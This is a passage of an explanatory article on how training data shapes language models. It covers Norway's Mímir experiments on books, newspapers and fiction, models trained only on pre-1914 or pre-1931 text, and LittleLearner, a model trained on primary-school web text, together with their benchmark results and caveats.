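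To write like a cardiologist, a model needs some idea of how cardiologists write, so the effect of roles on tone is evidence that models have this kind of shared knowledge. The accuracy tests provide little evidence either way, because their questions mean the same thing whether or not the model recognises the role.

*Principled Personas* (2025) reports that expert roles usually helped or made no difference, but that irrelevant details about the persona, such as a name or a colour, often lowered performance, even in the largest models tested. A starship captain in a prompt about school mathematics is much the same kind of irrelevant detail.

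## Norwegian models trained with and without books and fiction

To find out what books contribute to a language model, researchers have to train models on different text and compare the results, because changing the prompt doesn't change the training data. The National Library of Norway and two universities did this in 2024, in a project that grew out of a dispute over payment.

### Why the government wanted the experiment

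In November 2023, Norwegian rights holders demanded compensation for the use of their work to train generative AI. On 8 December, the Ministry of Culture and Equality asked the National Library to investigate, according to NTNU's *The project “MIMIR” on copyrighted content*. To design a payment scheme, the government needed to know how much Norwegian models benefited from copyrighted text.

The National Library worked with the University of Oslo and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) on the project, called Mímir. They had about six months to collect the text, train the models, write the tests and report. The library says in its report, *The Mímir Project* (2024), that the deadline influenced every decision. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2025) later wrote in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* that adding both books and newspapers tended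 to improve performance, while adding fiction seemed to harm it.

### Seventeen models

All 17 models have 7 billion parameters and the same architecture as Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. The researchers assembled two main collections of text. The *base* collection has 40.1 billion words and leaves out material protected by Norwegian copyright. The *extended* collection has 82.1 billion words and includes protected books and newspapers.

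The researchers first trained four core models. Two started with random parameters, and one of these trained on the base collection and the other on the extended collection. The remaining two used the same collections but started from the parameters of Mistral 7B, which had already been trained on a large body of mostly English text. Nobody outside Mistral AI knows exactly what that text contained. Each core model trained on about 160 billion words of the project's text, so those with the smaller collection repeated it more times.

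To compare types of protected text, the researchers made nine copies of the base model they had trained from scratch. They trained each copy on about 25 billion more words from a different selection of text, such as newspapers, non-fiction or fiction. The remaining four of the 17 models are versions of the core models instruction-tuned on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses.

### Results with books and newspapers

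The researchers tested the models on 28 tasks in nine groups. For each task, they tried several prompts and included 0, 1, 4 or 16 solved examples, then used the best result. The table ranks the four core models in each group, with 1 as the best. Some models tied.

| Task group | From scratch, base | From scratch, extended | From Mistral, base | From Mistral, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
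| Fairness and truthfulness | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Reading comprehension | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| World knowledge | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Norwegian language | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Summarisation | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Translation | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Variation and readability | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

In the text of its report, the National Library says the other Mistral-based model leads in fairness and Norwegian language, so those two rows are less certain.

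Among the models trained from scratch, the model trained on the extended collection ranked higher than the base model in all nine groups and scored 6.73% higher on average. Protected text seems to have helped, but the two collections differ in other ways. Protected books and newspapers account for only about 26 billion of the 42 billion additional words, so other text may have contributed. The base model also made about four passes through its collection, compared with about two for the extended model. This difference probably matters less, since research on training with scarce text has found no noticeable harm from four repetitions.

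For the models that started from Mistral, the benefit mostly disappeared. The model trained on the extended collection ranked higher in four groups, lower in three and level in two. The researchers call the overall difference very small and say they would need further tests to know whether it was statistically significant. A model already trained on a wide range of text may gain less from another collection of books. Mistral's original training text may also have included books, which would make the comparison less clear.

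The nine further-trained copies give a more detailed picture. The National Library reports these changes in average score, relative to the base model trained from scratch:

| Text used for further training | Words available | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | 20.3 billion | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion | +6.37% |
| Original (untranslated) books and newspapers | 22.4 billion | +5.51% |
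| Non-fiction books | 12.4 billion | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | 5.3 billion | −1.40% |

The other four selections were all books, all books with newspapers, original books, and translated books. None of them lowered the average score.

Newspapers account for most of the improvement. Non-fiction books helped about half as much on their own, and adding them to newspapers brought only another 0.15 percentage points. The researchers trained one model on each selection, so a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

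These comparisons also lack a *matched control*, a second model that differs only in the thing under test, here the training text. The copies trained on about 16% more words than the base model they were compared with, so some of their gains may come from the additional training. A matched control would have continued training on the base collection for just as long. The fiction model's result is more striking because it scored lower despite its extra training.

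Instruction tuning raised the overall scores of all four core models by similar amounts. The researchers concluded that the main differences between the models came from pretraining. But they tuned only the core models, not the copy trained on fiction, so the experiment has no instruction-tuned fiction model to compare with one trained on newspapers or non-fiction.

### Where fiction helped

The average for fiction combines opposite effects. The fiction model produced more varied text than the other models but did worst in grammar and punctuation. The researchers call this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian Nobel laureate whose novels often go on for pages without a full stop.

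The score for variation and readability is a limited measure of good writing because it depends on repetition, sentence length and the number of long words. A model that has learned from dialogue might write shorter sentences with simpler words and get a better readability score without telling better stories. It could also leave out punctuation for effect, as some novelists do, and score lower on the language tests.

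Fiction's poor average also isn't a reason to leave novels out of a general model's training data. The model trained from scratch on the extended collection, which included fiction, scored higher than any of the nine copies. But fiction made up only about 6% of that collection, so its effect may have been too small to notice.

### Possible reasons for the lower scores

The tests may favour models trained on newspapers, because several measure factual knowledge, accurate summarising or conventional prose, all of which are common in newspapers. The researchers acknowledge that they had no proper way to assess creativity in Norwegian, and that their tests may favour commercially valuable tasks that are easy to automate. Novels might teach a model how people hint, joke or change the subject, but few of the tests would measure that.

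The order of training may also matter. The fiction model trained only on fiction for its last 25 billion words, so it may have learned patterns that suit novels and lost some that suit other text. The same novels might have done less harm if the researchers had mixed them with other text throughout training. The National Library suggests that a better experiment would remove one type of text at a time from the extended collection and train a new model from scratch on the rest. The researchers estimate that comparing the two methods would have taken about five times as much computing.

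Fiction was also one of the smaller selections, so training went through it more than five times, compared with about twice for newspapers. Repetition alone is unlikely to explain the lower score, because the selection of translated books was even smaller, at 4.7 billion words, and the model trained on it didn't fall below the base model. Many of those translations were presumably novels, which makes fiction in general a less likely cause.

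Dialogue could explain part of the problem with grammar and punctuation, because characters speak in fragments and interrupt each other. Older spelling could also contribute, because Norway has reformed its spelling several times since 1900 and protected books can be decades old. But older non-fiction has the same spellings, and non-fiction improved the average score. The project did not train a model on fiction with the dialogue removed or the spelling modernised, so neither explanation has been tested directly.

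The 1.40% fall could also be due to chance, since it is small for an average over tasks with different kinds of scores and comes from one model. Training the same model again on the same novels would show how much the result varies.

### What the tests leave out

None of the nine task groups tested whether a model could carry out a vague or allusive instruction. A request for a leaving speech in the style of a particular novelist, for example, would have been a more relevant test of what novels contribute.

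The closest task in the Mímir Project was NorIdiom, which tests idioms by having the model generate text. The project's list of tests, *mimir evaluation*, includes it in the Norwegian language group, which also covers grammar and punctuation. A model could therefore score low for the group even if it did well on idioms. Even a high score on NorIdiom wouldn't show that a model can act on an instruction containing an idiom.

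The scoring method also made instructions less important. The researchers kept the best result from several prompts, so misunderstanding any one of them hurt a model's score less. With up to 16 solved examples in a prompt, a model could often infer the task from the examples alone. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can do a task at all, but it shows little about how well the model understands a person's request without examples.

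The base model also had some knowledge of literature. Its training collection excluded protected works but could still include novels whose copyright had expired and web pages about newer ones. Hershcovich and colleagues point out that the Norwegian result does not establish what fiction contributes to cultural interpretation. They suggest comparing historical fiction, contemporary fiction, general text and scholarly commentary while controlling the amount of training. This comparison would also help show whether a model needs the novels themselves or can learn enough from what critics write about them.

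### Other experiments with books

Results in other languages also depend on what researchers measure. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), an earlier study of English models, found that including varied sources such as books and web text generally helped. Some later experiments measured how well models predict text rather than how well they perform tasks.

*Stacked from One* (2026) examined Books3, a large collection of copyrighted books that disappeared from the internet after allegations of infringement. The researchers continued pretraining Llama-2-7B so that it could process more text at once. Models trained this way without Books3 had higher *perplexity*, meaning they were worse at predicting the next piece of text. The researchers suspect that professionally written books are better structured and contain less noise than other text.

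The Books3 result seems to conflict with the Norwegian one, but the two experiments are hard to compare. Books3 covers many subjects as well as fiction, so its benefit could come from non-fiction, which seems to have provided most of the benefit from books in the Norwegian experiment. One of the test sets also consisted of old books, which a model should predict better if it was trained on more books. Lower perplexity doesn't guarantee better summaries or a better understanding of requests.

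*Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) isolates the effect of fiction more clearly by comparing two versions of BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns by filling in missing words. One version learned from Wikipedia alone, and the other from Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of novels that OpenAI used to train the first GPT. The researchers tested both on text from Wikipedia.

The version trained only on Wikipedia made better predictions overall, as expected given that its training text was closer to the test text. But the version also trained on fiction was better at predicting words such as "you" and "could", which the researchers connect with the way characters speak. They also found that fiction improved the model's ability to track people's identities through a text.

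That result matters because people often use these words in requests, such as "Could you make this shorter?" Encyclopedias rarely contain requests or address the reader directly. Fiction may therefore help a model learn how people make requests, even when they don't allude to any book. But predicting "could" in a sentence is very different from doing what someone asks, and a model could also learn such phrases from emails or online discussions.

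An experiment with Québec French shows that removing one type of text can affect some of a model's abilities but not others. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), researchers adapted CroissantLLM, a French and English model with 1.35 billion parameters, to Québec French. They removed one genre at a time and repeated more of the remaining text, so that every version trained on 30 million tokens. This comparison is more closely matched than the one from the further training in Norway.

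Formal text contributed most to learning regional expressions, although one might expect casual conversation to contribute more. Scores on a grammar test stayed between 89.5% and 90.3% no matter which genre the researchers removed. But removing informal text raised accuracy on a sentiment test in standard French from 53.1% to 65.0%. Informal text evidently interfered with that task, but it may still help a model understand how people talk. Similarly, novels could interfere with the Norwegian tests and still be useful for other tasks.

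Some researchers have trained models almost entirely on old books, newspapers and other historical text, but those models differ from ordinary ones in far more than their knowledge of fiction.

### The agreement with Norwegian newspapers

The Norwegian government commissioned Mímir to inform a decision about payment, and it paid for newspapers first. On 19 December 2025, the National Library signed an agreement with Kopinor, which licenses copyrighted works on behalf of Norwegian authors and publishers. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* took effect in 2026 and costs 45 million Norwegian kroner a year, adjusted for inflation from 2027.

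The agreement allows the National Library of Norway to train language models on newspaper text. The articles must be at least a year old, according to the library's annual report, *Årsrapport 2025* (2026). The agreement excludes books, photographs, magazines and the specialist press, and publishers can withdraw their articles from future training. The agreement also doesn't govern what an existing model learned before the library trained it further.

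The library may publish the resulting models, but it needs separate permission to share the collection of articles. Its licence allows commercial use with two main restrictions (National Library of Norway, 2026). Users must not deliberately recreate the training text or offer a service whose main purpose is to replace the newspapers, unless they have a separate agreement with the rights holders.

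The library launched new models in its Borealis series in August 2026. Their pretraining and later fine-tuning both used newspaper text, according to *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) by Sigma2, which provides the project's supercomputers. In September, Norwegian newspapers received their first payment for such training, the full 45 million kroner, according to Digi.no's *Rekordutbetaling til norske forfattere og utgivere*.

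Progress on books has been slower than on newspapers. Kopinor's *Årsmelding 2025* (2026) describes separate negotiations over the two, and the parties have since agreed terms for books. But the government's 2027 budget proposal, presented in October 2026, included no money to implement that agreement. Representatives of authors and publishers objected in Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), an article addressed to the culture minister. They argued that newspapers can't replace the long connected texts, complex reasoning and literary language that books offer.

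Kopinor's members would benefit from the payments, and Mímir's results only partly support their argument. Non-fiction improved the scores, though less than newspapers did, while the case for novels depends largely on abilities that the project didn't test. The present agreement allows the library to train a model on old newspapers, including reviews of Jon Fosse's novels, but not on the novels themselves.

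## Models trained only on text from before 1914 or 1931

The Norwegian researchers added fiction to a modern mixture of text and measured the effect. A cutoff date changes the training text much more, because it removes everything written later. Text from before 1931 may include Mark Antony's speech and all of Jane Austen, but it can't include anything about Monty Python, *Star Trek* or email. Comparing a model trained only on such text with an ordinary model is therefore a rough test of whether following instructions requires modern culture, but a poor test of whether it requires literature, since the older text includes novels.

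### talkie and its modern twin

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. The researchers chose that date because works published through 1930 are out of copyright in the United States.

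They also trained a comparison model on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages, using the same architecture and amount of compute. This model is a better matched control than the Norwegian project had for its fiction model.

Talkie and its twin had similar scores on language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on knowledge. Removing the questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered roughly halved that gap. So a model can apparently learn to process English about as well without any modern text. These were standard benchmarks, though, and a model can do well on them without having to interpret an allusion in a request.

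Poor copies of the old texts may explain part of the remaining gap. The texts were all originally on paper, and the software that turns scanned pages into text makes many mistakes. In talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City becomes the "Emerald Cit4". Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. With the same amount of computing, models trained on transcriptions from conventional scanning software reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription programs are more accurate, but they sometimes inserted modern facts into the old texts.

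This handicap makes talkie's results on language understanding more impressive, but it also makes the gap in knowledge harder to interpret, because talkie may have missed facts that were in its books but illegible. The two collections also cover different subjects, and Levine and colleagues suspect this contributed to the gap.

They tried a more extreme test of missing background knowledge by asking such models to write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s. The prompt contained several working programs as examples. The models trained on old text solved a few problems but did far worse than models trained on the web, even with 100 attempts per problem. One prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places forward, and talkie changed a plus sign to a minus sign to write the decoding function. Every correct program was either a single simple line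 or a small change to an example. The examples evidently made up for only a little of the missing knowledge.

### Learning to answer from cookbooks and etiquette manuals

After pretraining alone, talkie was a *base model*, one that continues text but doesn't reliably carry out requests. Tuning it on modern instructions and responses would have taught it modern facts and a modern idea of how an assistant behaves. Levine and colleagues used a different procedure:

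1. They extracted pairs of instructions and responses from old reference works with a regular layout, and trained talkie on them. The sources included etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and collections of fables. A recipe under a heading, for instance, can become a request for the dish and its answer.
2. They generated new prompts for tasks such as summarising a document or keeping up a conversation. talkie wrote answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them, and training made the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. On prompts kept out of training, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
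3. They generated conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6, selected the better ones and trained talkie on those.

The rating of 2.0 seems to describe talkie after training on the manuals but before Claude's judgments had any effect. If so, the manuals alone produced a fairly poor assistant, and much of the improvement needed a modern model's help. Claude only judged answers in the second step, so talkie had little chance to learn modern references from it. Its judgments could still pass on modern taste, and an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters wrote in listicles after this stage. Claude also supplied both the training signal and the final ratings, so part of the rise may reflect Claude's preferences.

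The old manuals may also have changed the period that talkie answers from. The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested talkie before its release, asked 100 copies what year it was. The median answer was around 1860, according to Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* Breen thinks the base model knows the 1920s well, but that tuning on books such as an 1859 etiquette guide moved the chat version towards the Victorian era. That seems plausible, though Breen gives no comparison with the base model's answers. If he's right, a few reference books can change which part of its knowledge a model draws on by default.

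Modern instructions can make talkie fail in a more basic way. The programmer Willison (2026) gave it a favourite test prompt, "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG is an image format that a language model can write as text. talkie's reply stated that such an SVG "was generated in 1860" and described the pelican perched on the saddle, but included no question about what an SVG was. Its training text covered pelicans and bicycles, but not the term that specified what to produce.

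Weak instruction tuning might also explain talkie's response. It treated the command as a topic to write about, which a weakly tuned model might do even when the words are familiar. Asking it to describe a picture of a pelican on a bicycle, or adding a definition of SVG to the original prompt, would help separate weak tuning from missing knowledge.

The matched comparison doesn't cover instruction following, because the talkie project's collection of models includes the web-trained twin only as a base model. Someone could tune the twin the same way as talkie, then ask both models for an office speech like Mark Antony's at Caesar's funeral and an outage notice like the Dead Parrot sketch. Both models could have learned about Antony's speech in training, but the sketch is too recent to appear in talkie's training text. If knowledge of the reference matters, talkie should do worse than the twin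 mainly on the outage notice, and a plain description of the sketch should reduce the difference.

### Answers made from old words

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to keep modern language out of instruction tuning as well. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. It was trained on about two and a half passes through 54 billion tokens, almost 98% of them from books in Harvard's libraries.

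Luo and colleagues built their tuning examples by starting with the answers. Each answer had to come from a passage in an old source and could contain only words from that passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program discarded any answer that broke the rule, with some allowance for scanning errors and different forms of a word.

Luo and colleagues then needed instructions to go with the answers. For a small set, Claude Opus wrote 1,000 instructions, and human reviewers checked them for modern knowledge. The small set also included 30 dialogues, half from parliamentary debates and half from works by writers such as Dickens and the ancient satirist Lucian. For a large set, they trained TypewriterLM to write an instruction that would fit a given answer. Another model filtered the results, leaving 287,860 pairs. They used the two sets to tune two versions of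 TypewriterLM.

The table compares four base models on ARC, which consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Training text | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | HellaSwag in older prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM (7B) | 1700–1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
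| talkie (13B) | before 1931 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | up to 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% | 54.0% |

TypewriterLM did no better than GPT-2 XL, a model about a fifth of its size, on any of the three original tests. These models differ in size, amount of training and training text, so the table can't show how much the cutoff lowered scores.

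The last column is more informative. Luo and colleagues first removed questions that required modern knowledge, which left scenes about activities such as cooking, fishing and looking after animals, but this barely changed the scores. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 2,048 of the remaining questions in 19th-century prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The modern models' scores fell, TypewriterLM's rose, and Qwen's lead over talkie shrank from 16 points to less than 2.

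If the rewriting had only made the questions harder, TypewriterLM should have done worse too. Familiarity with the style seems to have mattered, even though the scenes were about ordinary life. Qwen may also have seen some of the original questions in its training data, and rewriting them would reduce that advantage. Still, a model that knows how people bake can lose accuracy when someone describes baking in an unfamiliar way. References that a writer assumes readers share could cause the same problem.

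### How well TypewriterLM follows instructions

Luo and colleagues compared TypewriterLM's answers with those of GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters and a training cutoff of 1900. GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern models had written freely. The judge, GPT-4o mini, preferred TypewriterLM's answers 46.5% of the time when TypewriterLM had trained on the small set and 42.0% when it had trained on the large one.

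With 376 prompts, chance could move these figures by about 5 points in either direction, so the small-set version may be as good as GPT-1900, while the large-set version is probably worse. Neither result is impressive for a model more than twice GPT-1900's size. The rule about old words may have made TypewriterLM less helpful, but a modern judge might also give higher scores to answers that sound modern.

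IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, so its scores don't depend on a judge's taste. Neither version of TypewriterLM differed significantly from GPT-1900 on this test. Compared with talkie, the large-set version was significantly worse on one of four measures and the small-set version on all four. These comparisons used 263 prompts, so they could have missed moderate differences. Still, the results suggest that a model can learn the basics of following instructions from answers made almost entirely of old words, and that more examples help with exact requirements.

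Before running these tests, Luo and colleagues removed prompts that a model with only historical knowledge couldn't reasonably answer. This left 376 of the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval, a general collection of requests, and 263 of the 541 in IFEval. Another language model did the sorting, so these numbers are approximate, but they suggest that around half of the instructions in two widely used tests assume some knowledge of the modern world. That knowledge could be about computers or recent politics rather than films and comedy. The filtering made the comparison between models trained on old text fairer, but it also excluded the instructions most likely to show what modern knowledge contributes.

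Instruction tuning also let the models use more of their knowledge. Luo and colleagues described historical events and asked each model for the year and further details. For events that predate its cutoff, talkie got both right 2.9% of the time before tuning and 34.5% afterwards. The large tuning set raised TypewriterLM's score from 0.9% to 6.2%. Talkie's base model had probably learned many of these facts but didn't answer the questions, though tuning might have taught it a few.

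### Modern facts in old collections

Some modern text got past the filters. talkie can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its 7-billion-parameter predecessor could name Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. TypewriterLM gave the date of Czechoslovakia's founding as 1918. Luo and colleagues traced this to a series of reports on American mineral resources. The series began in 1882, and the records gave that year as the date of later volumes too.

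Little information about later events seems to have leaked into the models. When Luo and colleagues asked about events after each model's cutoff, the tuned version of talkie showed some knowledge of 0.9% of them, and no version of TypewriterLM showed knowledge of more than 0.6%. That is too little to account for the scores on general tests. However, leaked attitudes and phrases would be harder to detect, and they matter more for understanding idioms.

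A larger model would help show which weaknesses come from the cutoff and which from limited training. Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, and planned to release a model as capable as GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. That model had apparently not appeared by September, when *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest such models.

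### Does a period model know its own period best?

Questions about the nineteenth century should favour a model trained on little else but text from that period. For *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used 187 historical texts to write 866 questions about the English-speaking world from 1831 to 1930. They avoided famous authors, and four modern models failed every attempt to fill in missing names from the books, so memorised passages are unlikely to explain the results.

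Each question specifies whose view the answer should reflect. One asks how important the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India, and the correct answer is the one the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu would have given in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had taken the lead years before Macaulay's memorandum on the subject. A wrong option, from a British government report of 1882, credits Macaulay.

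For models that make their probabilities available, Underwood and colleagues measured how likely each model considered the authentic answer and several wrong ones. The score for an answer of n tokens is an average:

score = (1/n) × Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens)

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice, but an answer's style can affect its score more than its content does. Suppose a modern model gives each token of a correct but old-fashioned answer a probability of 0.05, and each token of a wrong but modern-sounding answer 0.10. The model will choose the wrong answer, even if it has learned the facts.

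Underwood and colleagues also had models write their own answers, which a Claude model compared with authentic ones. The table shows both kinds of result as percentages. "Fill-in" questions call for a missing phrase or sentence. "Passages" cover short texts from a given point of view and, in the written test, lines of dialogue.

| Model | Likelihood: fill-in | Likelihood: passages | Likelihood: knowledge | Written: fill-in | Written: passages | Written: knowledge |
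|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 |
| talkie, instruction-tuned | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| talkie's web-trained twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 | – | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 | 19.1 | 20.2 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | – | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | – | – | – | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

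When models were scored by likelihood, the talkie base model did best in every category. Its lead over its twin is good evidence that training on period text teaches a model how people wrote at the time. But a model can learn much of this style quickly. Further training on period text raised a small version of Qwen from 8.6% to 36.2% on the fill-in questions, close to talkie's 39.5%.

In the written test, the leading modern models did far better than talkie. Part of the reason is that this test included the GPT models, which are much more capable than talkie's twin and for which Underwood and colleagues had no likelihood scores. But the order also changed among models included in both tests. talkie was well ahead of Qwen 2.5 72B on fill-in questions scored by likelihood, but behind it in the written test, where Underwood and colleagues used Qwen's instruction-tuned version.

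A model can get a good likelihood score just by giving the authentic answer a higher probability than the others, but to write an answer it has to interpret a long and unusual instruction, work out what is missing and produce it. Underwood and colleagues think talkie's tuning left it poorly equipped for the complexity of even the fill-in questions. Its base model gave the authentic answer the highest probability 39.5% of the time but wrote an acceptable one only 1.5% of the time. The problem therefore seems to be talkie's ability to use what it has learned, more than a lack of training text about the period.

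The tuned version of talkie beat GPT-4o at writing passages, 32.9 to 26.0, but the difference is within the range Underwood and colleagues would expect from noise. It trailed GPT-5.6 by much more. Based on their comparison with human judgments, a reader shown one answer from each would prefer GPT-5.6's about 69% of the time. They left Anthropic's models out of the test because Claude did the judging.

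Modern models depended on the description of the speaker as well as on what they knew about the past. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong descriptions, its score for passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3, and its other scores fell by 6 to 7 points. By contrast, talkie had trouble giving answers that fit the right decade, despite being trained on a century of text. A program that estimates when a text was written placed its answers an average of 12.6 years too late, compared with 4.0 years for GPT-6 Astra.

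The strongest modern models still caricature the past. They put "thee" and "thou" into nineteenth-century dialogue where the characters wouldn't have used them, and make women implausibly pious. When Underwood and colleagues showed reasoning models their own poor answers beside authentic ones, the models picked the authentic answer 71–84% of the time.

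## Models trained on schoolbook or encyclopedia material

Text from before 1931 leaves out the modern world but still contains plenty of difficult material, such as patents and scientific journals. Two projects from 2026 restricted their training text by content instead of date. One kept only web pages simple enough for an American primary school, and the other worked from a selection of encyclopedia articles. Neither tested idioms or allusions, but both trained control models on less restricted text.

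### Filtering the web down to fifth grade

In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) asked whether further training gives a model new abilities or only brings out what it learned in pretraining. This is hard to tell with an ordinary model because nobody knows everything in its pretraining data. They therefore built a collection of text that stops at the end of fifth grade, when American pupils are about 11.

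The text came from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. Having language models grade every page would have cost about $46 million, so the researchers used cheaper methods for most of the work:

1. They took ratings of the age at which people learn each word, and dropped any page on which more than 5% of the words had a rating above 12.
2. Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded a sample of pages against American curriculum standards. The researchers trained a fast classifier on those grades and ran it on the remaining pages.
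3. A slower and stronger classifier checked the pages that had passed.
4. A set of rules removed pages with algebra, exponents and other advanced notation.
5. More text remained than they needed, so they removed pages containing words typical of advanced text.

For the last step, they gave each word w a score:

score(w) = log₂(frequency of w in advanced text / frequency of w in primary-school text)

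A word that is eight times as frequent in advanced text scores 3. Pages with high-scoring words were removed first, leaving a collection of 88 billion tokens.

Li and colleagues tested the filter on 460 passages of known grade level, from sources that included textbooks, *Charlotte's Web* and *Macbeth*. It rejected every passage above fifth grade, but also about 65% of the primary-school passages, mostly those with longer sentences and words. The researchers accepted this loss to get a sharp boundary. As a result, the filter also removes text about ordinary life, such as an article by a parent whose son had pushed a Lego piece up his nose.

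### Three sizes of LittleLearner

The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters on this collection. For each model, they trained a matched control on the same amount of text from FineWeb-Edu, without the grade filter.

The smallest LittleLearner beat its control on mathematics problems up to fifth grade. Li and colleagues suggest that the control used some of its limited capacity on algebra and calculus. The control was also worse at predicting primary-school text, scoring 0.712 bits per byte against LittleLearner's 0.622 (lower is better), according to the model card for LittleLearner's *unfiltered-0.6b-base*. These results support the case for narrow training when the model has to be very small. But at larger sizes, the models and their controls did about equally well on primary-school mathematics.

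A larger LittleLearner did somewhat better on problems from grades 6 and 7, which overlap with primary-school arithmetic, but not on problems from grade 8. Further training didn't close the gap either. The researchers tuned the 5-billion-parameter model on worked solutions and then used *reinforcement learning*, which rewarded correct answers to make them more likely. This improved its primary-school mathematics but helped little on harder problems, where the control improved much more. Practising on problems from all grades helped LittleLearner no more than practising on primary-school problems alone. Much longer training might have worked better.

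The researchers also put three solved examples in the prompt. The table shows how the tuned 5-billion-parameter model did with different kinds of example.

| Examples in the prompt | Problems up to grade 5 | Harder problems | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 6.0% | 352 characters |
| Solved in full sentences | 36.8% | 5.9% | 374 characters |
| Solved in equations only | 17.0% | 1.6% | 99 characters |
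| Answers without working | 9.2% | 0.2% | 41 characters |

The examples changed the form of the answers but not what the model could do. When the examples were short, the model wrote short answers and probably scored lower because it no longer wrote out the steps it needed. A model can therefore pick up the format a prompt implies and do the task worse as a result.

Explaining the method in the prompt, with numerical examples, changed neither LittleLearner's answers nor its scores. In the idiom experiments, however, telling Gemma-3 27B what an idiom meant helped it a great deal. Gemma is a much larger model, and a definition is easier to apply than a procedure for long division. LittleLearner's failure with mathematics is therefore weak evidence about how it would handle an allusion explained in the prompt.

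### A cat with two faces

Li and colleagues describe LittleLearner on the project's website as "a language model that only knows what a 5th grader knows", but in their paper they warn against treating it as a model of a child. For example, it is better at dividing by two-digit numbers than by one-digit numbers, although children learn to divide by one-digit numbers first.

LittleLearner gave wrong answers about two shared references that were unfamiliar to it. Schrödinger's cat is a physics thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks, and people also use the phrase for anything undecided. Asked what Schrödinger's cat was, LittleLearner answered "a cat with two faces", while the control correctly described a thought experiment in quantum mechanics. LittleLearner also identified E = mc² as a mathematical constant and the name of a famous character from *Star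 Wars*.

Li and colleagues observe that on such questions the model builds an explanation out of familiar ideas instead of expressing uncertainty. If a user told it to "treat the merger as Schrödinger's cat until Friday", it seems likely that it would make up a meaning instead of requesting clarification. However, the published answers are only a few examples, and they come from the base model, which had no chat training in expressing uncertainty.

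The answer about E = mc² also suggests that *Star Wars* material passed the filter, which targets difficult concepts and vocabulary. Much of popular culture contains neither. LittleLearner's training data probably includes many fairy tales, and the model may answer questions about film characters better than questions about physics. Comparing it with its control therefore tests the effect of removing advanced knowledge, not cultural knowledge in general.

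### Teaching LittleLearner to take instructions

The 5-billion-parameter model also has a chat version. According to LittleLearner's model card, the chat version's tuning data included solved mathematics problems, 15,000 general conversations and examples of format instructions, such as giving only the answer, showing the steps or keeping to a certain length. The chat version followed format instructions 90% of the time when they were in the user's message. With a system message that had been kept out of training, it followed them 85% of the time.

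A model pretrained almost entirely on primary-school text can evidently learn to follow simple, explicit instructions. However, it was trained on these types of instruction, and the model card gives no score for the control, so we can't tell whether pretraining on a wider range of text would have made it follow instructions more reliably, or do better on types it wasn't trained on.

In the final phase of pretraining, Li and colleagues also mixed in a small amount of instruction data to prepare for chat, which Gemini had rewritten to suit the primary-school curriculum. Without such data, they could not tune either LittleLearner or its control into a coherent chat model. The control had trained on a much wider range of educational pages, so broader material alone was not enough at this scale. Hewitt and colleagues needed very little tuning to get Llama-2-7B to answer requests, but that model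 had trained on far more text.

### Turning encyclopedia articles into conversations

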